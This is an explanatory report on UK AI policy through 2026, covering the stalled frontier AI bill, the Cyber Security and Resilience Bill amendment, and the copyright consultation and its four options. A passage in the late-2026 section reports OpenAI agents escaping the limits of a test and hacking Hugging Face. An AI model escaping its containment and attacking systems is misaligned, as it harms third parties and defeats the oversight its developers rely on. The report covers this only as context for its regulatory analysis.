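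This explains why no bill appeared during the rest of Clark's term, but it is a less persuasive reason for giving up the short bill. The testing duty concerned a few developers, whereas copyright had set the government against much of the creative sector. By combining the two, Kyle made the simpler measure depend on the harder one. He could have passed a short safety bill first and dealt with copyright separately. In his July 2024 statement, he had argued that a narrow law would quickly give developers certainty without affecting people who only used AI.

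In her answers in February and July 2025, Clark also argued that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them. There is a good case for this, because the same model may summarise emails in an office and help to diagnose patients in a hospital, where a health regulator understands the dangers better than a general AI regulator would. The government has also acted against particular uses. In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) cited a ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent.

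However, Kyle had designed the frontier AI bill to cover developers and leave users alone, and in November 2024 Clark described it as complementary to regulation at the point of use. A health regulator can stop a hospital from using an unsafe product, but it has no obvious way to inspect a general-purpose model before release. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, also found that developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, although these organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks.

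The wish for growth connects most of these explanations. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), one speaker said that the UK "fears impeding growth" and points to the damage regulation has done to innovation in Europe. The speaker added that ministers were legislating on cyber security across the economy but had "hesitated" to do the same for AI safety. The government was courting AI investment, so a dispute with Washington and a loss of business were much the same risk. That risk is the most plausible reason for the delay in early 2025, although the direct evidence for it comes from anonymous sources. The plan for a wider bill then delayed the law past Clark's time in office.

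### The law in late 2026

The question became more urgent after Clark left. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah described the incident in a letter of 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) and asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

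On the same day, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill and a single regulator able to enforce it in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee wanted the law to cover the entire AI supply chain, which would go well beyond Labour's 2024 promise.

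The government turned instead to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. On 12 October, Narayan told MPs that he was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-enabled cyber attacks and "loss of control", when an AI system acts outside human direction (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). His examples were reporting near misses and properly investigating AI incidents.

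The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith (2026) interpreted it much more broadly in her opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that ministers would be able to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. She objected that the government had introduced these powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament little chance to examine them.

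If Smith's reading is right, the amendment would revive part of the short bill. But it would cover developers as critical suppliers, for example because an energy company or data centre used their models. The bill described in 2024 would have covered developers because their models were powerful, whoever used them. The new powers might therefore not cover a model that no essential service had adopted, such as one not yet released.

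Smith also warned that regulation slows access to AI models, and Britain depends on American and Chinese ones. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The higher EU figure fits her warning, but the UK had no frontier AI law, so the 7% must have other causes.

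On 18 November a Commons committee chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne stated plainly that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps. They include the lack of:

- statutory powers to get access to models
- independent checks on companies' safety claims
- compulsory reporting of incidents
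- powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a model.

The committee called for targeted legislation and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also wanted an international convention on AI safety, and asked for evidence on how the UK could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure one.

Narayan put more weight on international action. In his October speech he said that no single country could deal with these challenges alone and that AI would be a central focus of the G20 presidency. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not commit to a frontier AI bill. He had a point about the limits of national law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction. But an international agreement may take years, and countries usually need their own laws to enforce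 one. The UK had also turned down the Paris declaration partly because it was too vague about global governance, and a text that satisfied both Washington and Beijing might well be vague too.

AISI still depends on voluntary cooperation. Narayan told MPs in October that the government had spent recent weeks working with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. By then AISI was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The committee valued this work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to the next model, or that any action will follow if AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

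## What happened to the consultation on AI and copyright?

In December 2024 the government proposed to let AI companies train their models on copyrighted works unless the owners objected. Only 3% of those who answered its online survey preferred that option, and ministers dropped it in March 2026 without choosing a replacement. The rules on AI training were therefore the same at the end of 2026 as when Clark took office. Clark shared responsibility for the consultation with Chris Bryant, but Bryant and Kyle did most of the arguing in Parliament.

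### What the law allows

Copyright lets authors, or the publishers who acquire their rights, control who may copy a work. It protects the author's words but not the facts or ideas in them. To train a large language model, a developer gathers billions of pieces of text and adjusts the model until it is good at predicting what comes next. The model learns statistical patterns, but the developer normally has to copy the text first. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, copying needs permission unless an exception applies.

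One exception covers text and data mining, the use of computers to analyse large amounts of material, but only for non-commercial research. A university linguist can use it to study thousands of novels, but a company building a chatbot for sale cannot. Another exception covers temporary copies. According to the UK government's consultation paper, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), some developers argue that the existing exceptions already allow them to train AI models in the UK, and rights holders reject this.

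Where the copying happens also matters, because each country's copyright law applies to copying done there. A company that copies a British novel in the United States can argue that this is "fair use", a defence that American courts assess case by case. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that rights holders and others had reportedly started more than 70 such cases, most involving fair use.

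The Conservatives had tried twice to settle the matter. Wiggin's *Copyright and Generative AI*, a law firm's briefing, recounts that they planned to extend the data mining exception to commercial use, then tried to get AI developers and the creative industries to agree a code of practice, and gave that up in February 2024. At the Times Tech Summit that autumn, Clark said she expected a solution by the end of the year. Pinsent Masons' *‘Good news’ as copyright and AI stand-off to end within months* quotes a lawyer at the firm who thought this "ambitious". The government published proposals on 17 December, but only for consultation, so the matter remained unsettled.

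### The four options

Suppose a British company copies a novelist's book into the training set for a commercial chatbot. The consultation, which ran until 25 February 2025, offered four options:

- Option 0 was to leave the law alone. The novelist could sue, but she would first have to find out that the company had used her book, and the company could argue that an existing exception covered the copying.
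- Option 1 was to require a licence in every case. The company would need permission before training, so the novelist or her publisher could refuse or name a price. A foreign company offering its chatbot in the UK would need a licence too, wherever it had trained the model.
- Option 2 was a broad data mining exception. The company could copy the book without asking or paying, and the novelist could not stop it.
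- Option 3 was a data mining exception with rights reservation, often called an opt-out. The company could copy the book if it had lawful access to it and nobody had reserved the rights. If the novelist or her publisher had reserved them in an accepted machine-readable format, the company would need a licence.

The government preferred option 3, a copyright exception, combined with measures to make developers disclose more about their training material. The European Union already had a similar exception. Bryant told MPs that the exception, the reservation system and the transparency measures were "contingent upon each other" (Hansard, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), and that none would go ahead without a technical way for people to reserve their rights.

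Option 3 would have given the novelist two further problems. Her contract might leave the publisher to decide whether to reserve the rights, and a reservation attached to one copy of the book might not protect other copies online. The government asked respondents what a developer should do about this second problem.

### The developers' case

The government largely adopted the developers' argument about investment. It wrote that unclear law led the big companies to train their models abroad, so the UK lost the investment and British authors could not use UK law against the copying. It said that small British firms suffered most because they could not move their training overseas. It also argued that a licence requirement would make matters worse, and that some of the most capable models might not be available in the UK.

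This is a better argument against option 1 than for option 3. Under option 3, a company choosing a country for its copyright law would still prefer Singapore, with its broad exception, or the United States if the courts accept fair use. Some respondents from the AI and research sectors objected that option 3 was stricter than the rules elsewhere. By March 2026 the UK government had accepted that it did not know how far copyright reform would secure significant investment in AI, or how much the country would gain from that investment.

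Other countries were taking different approaches. Australia announced in October 2025 that it would not create a data mining exception. Two months later, an Indian government paper proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on anything they could lawfully access, provided they paid for it. The UK had not included that option in its consultation, although it would have dealt with both access and payment, but not given copyright holders a right to refuse.

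The developers' case is stronger for firms that adapt existing models. The Startup Coalition, which represents new technology companies, told the government that many British start-ups do this, for example by training a general model further on specialised material. These start-ups often do the work in the UK, so British law applies and clearer rules would help them.

### The creators' case

Creators said companies should ask before copying their work, and objected that option 3 would make creators responsible for preventing the copying. They also wanted to be paid, because AI models can produce text, music and images that compete with the works used to train them.

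Their most practical objection was that no adequate opt-out existed. The most widely used tool is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists what automated crawlers should not access. More than half of news publishers were using it to block the main AI crawlers, and developers generally respected it, according to the UK government. But the file covers only the website it is on, so it cannot protect a book that also appears on other sites. It also does not let a site owner allow crawling for search engines while refusing the use of that same crawling for AI training.

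Asked for successful examples of an opt-out, Bryant conceded to MPs that there were none. He had spent part of a weekend trying to reserve rights online while posing as various musicians and artists, and found it "phenomenally difficult". His promise to wait for a working system was a safeguard, but it meant that creators had to judge the proposal without knowing how its main protection would work. BRAID (2025), a response from researchers in the arts and AI, argued that option 3 put the uncertain growth of the technology industry ahead of creative industries whose contribution was already evident.

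Creators had a weaker case for expecting option 1 to get them paid, because a developer could train abroad without a British licence, and the UK would then have to keep the developer's model off the market to enforce the rule. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee was more hopeful, and wanted the UK to become a leading home for AI developed under licence, with fair payment for creators (UK Parliament, 2026). Companies had signed more licensing deals by then, but they disclosed too little about them for the government to fully assess the effect. Some respondents worried that large rights holders would benefit more than individuals.

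### The responses

The government received a little over 11,500 responses, 10,112 of them through its online survey, according to the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025). Among those who used the survey:

| Option | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| 0: No change | 7% |
| 1: Licences in all cases | 88% |
| 2: Broad exception | 0.5% |
| 3: Exception with rights reservation (the government's preference) | 3% |
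| No preference given | 1.5% |

About 80 officials read the responses without using AI. They found similar views in the roughly 1,400 emails, although not every email named an option.

Creators and their organisations sent most of the responses, and more than 3,000 followed campaigners' templates, so these figures do not measure public opinion. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured one of the two exceptions. Still, the government had presented option 3 as a balance between the two sectors, and the creative industries rejected it almost completely.

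### The fight over the Data Bill

During the consultation, the Data (Use and Access) Bill was going through Parliament. In the Lords, Beeban Kidron led attempts to add a duty on AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they used. This duty would have let a novelist, for example, find out whether a company had copied her book, which would have helped her under any consultation option that left her with rights to enforce.

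The Commons repeatedly rejected transparency amendments that the Lords had voted for. On 22 May 2025 Kyle asked MPs to reject one of them, 49D, and said that the bill was never meant to deal with AI and copyright (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025)). In a later round, a minister said that copyright owners could already go to court and that the government was not changing their rights (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]*).

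That was true but did little to answer Kidron, since an author cannot easily sue a company if she does not know it has copied her work. In the consultation, the government had called greater transparency "a prerequisite" for its plan. Its disagreement with Kidron was mainly about timing. Ministers had some reason to design the disclosure rules with the rest of the reform, because creators wanted detailed legal duties and technology companies preferred general, voluntary commitments. But ministers had no date for that reform.

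The two Houses eventually agreed on a bill that required reports from the government but put no disclosure duty on AI companies. In June, Kyle (2025) told committee chairs that the government had added two further reporting requirements to the bill, "recognising the strength of feeling", and would set up a working group of members from different parties. The Act required ministers to publish an assessment of how each option would affect copyright owners and AI developers. They also had to publish a report on the use of copyrighted works in AI, with proposals on technical standards, access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement. Both were due before 18 March 2026, with a progress statement in the meantime.

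### Clark's part

Clark's brief included the Intellectual Property Office, and Bryant named her in the Commons as his partner in the consultation. The two had held meetings with the creative, media and AI sectors in September 2024. After one of these meetings, the British Copyright Council (2024) sent Clark recommendations on transparency. On the day the consultation launched, Bryant and Clark wrote jointly to the Commons culture committee (*Letter from Sir Chris Bryant MP*, 2025).

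In Parliament, however, Bryant took the lead. He made the launch statement (Bryant, 2024), answered MPs' questions the next day, and replied for the government in a debate the following April (Hansard, *Intellectual Property*, 2025). That made sense, since he was also in charge of the Data Bill.

Clark's recorded contribution is mostly written answers. In *Data Processing*, Clark (2024) told an MP in October that the government had not decided whether to legislate. After the consultation opened, she defended it mainly by stressing its conditions. On 31 January 2025 she wrote that any exception was "contingent upon having workable technical solutions in place". In another answer that day, she compared the plan with the EU's but accepted that technical standards and transparency needed more work.

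Clark was careful about what she promised. One MP wanted no exception until the reservation system worked "to the satisfaction of copyright holders". She replied on 7 February that the government would wait for "a workable system", which left ministers to judge whether it worked (Clark, 2025, *Copyright*). In an earlier answer under the same title, she did not say whether the government would take legal advice on the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, but quoted the consultation paper's assurance that any reform would respect the UK's obligations (Clark, 2025, *Copyright*). The question deserved a fuller reply, because international treaties allow exceptions only in "certain special cases" that do not unreasonably harm rights holders.

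Clark's answers changed little after the consultation closed. On 3 March she said that copying protected material in the UK infringes copyright unless the copier has a licence or an exception applies, and she repeated this in April, June and July. The statement is correct, but it does not settle whether an existing exception covers AI training, and it does not help authors when the copying takes place abroad. When an MP asked in April about compensation for past use, Clark referred to existing "mechanisms for redress". On 14 July, after the Data Bill had become law, she was still promising proposals "in due course". She did not discuss Kidron's amendments in any of these answers.

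### The decision in 2026

Clark left office before the government changed its position. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, later told a parliamentary committee that it had been "a mistake to start with a preferred model". In June 2026 she said at the SXSW London festival that "we got it wrong in the first instance", as Broadcast reported.

The government published both documents on 18 March 2026. It wrote in the report that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", and that it would not reform copyright until it was confident that the changes would work for creators and the economy. In *Letter from Rt Hon Lisa Nandy MP*, Nandy and Kendall (2026) announced four new areas of work, including digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or appearance), labels for AI-generated content and creators' control over their work. The report's firmest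 proposal, on a side issue, was to end copyright protection for computer-generated works with no human author.

In December 2024 ministers wrote that "This status quo cannot continue" and that waiting for the courts would not bring certainty in time. Fifteen months later, however, their plan included monitoring the courts. There were reasons to wait, because the American court cases could change where companies train their models and the evidence on investment was thin.

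A petition started by Phelan, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty to disclose training material, much as Kidron had. The government replied on 27 August 2026, promising only to look at best practice. By October, Caroline Dinenage, who chaired the Commons culture committee, could not tell which minister was responsible for AI and copyright after the abolition of DSIT. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked Ian Murray, by then the creative industries minister, who was responsible and when the consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would begin.

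At the end of 2026, the novelist was still in the position described under option 0. A company training a commercial model in the UK needed her permission unless it could show that an exception applied, but it had no general duty under UK law to tell her it had used her book.
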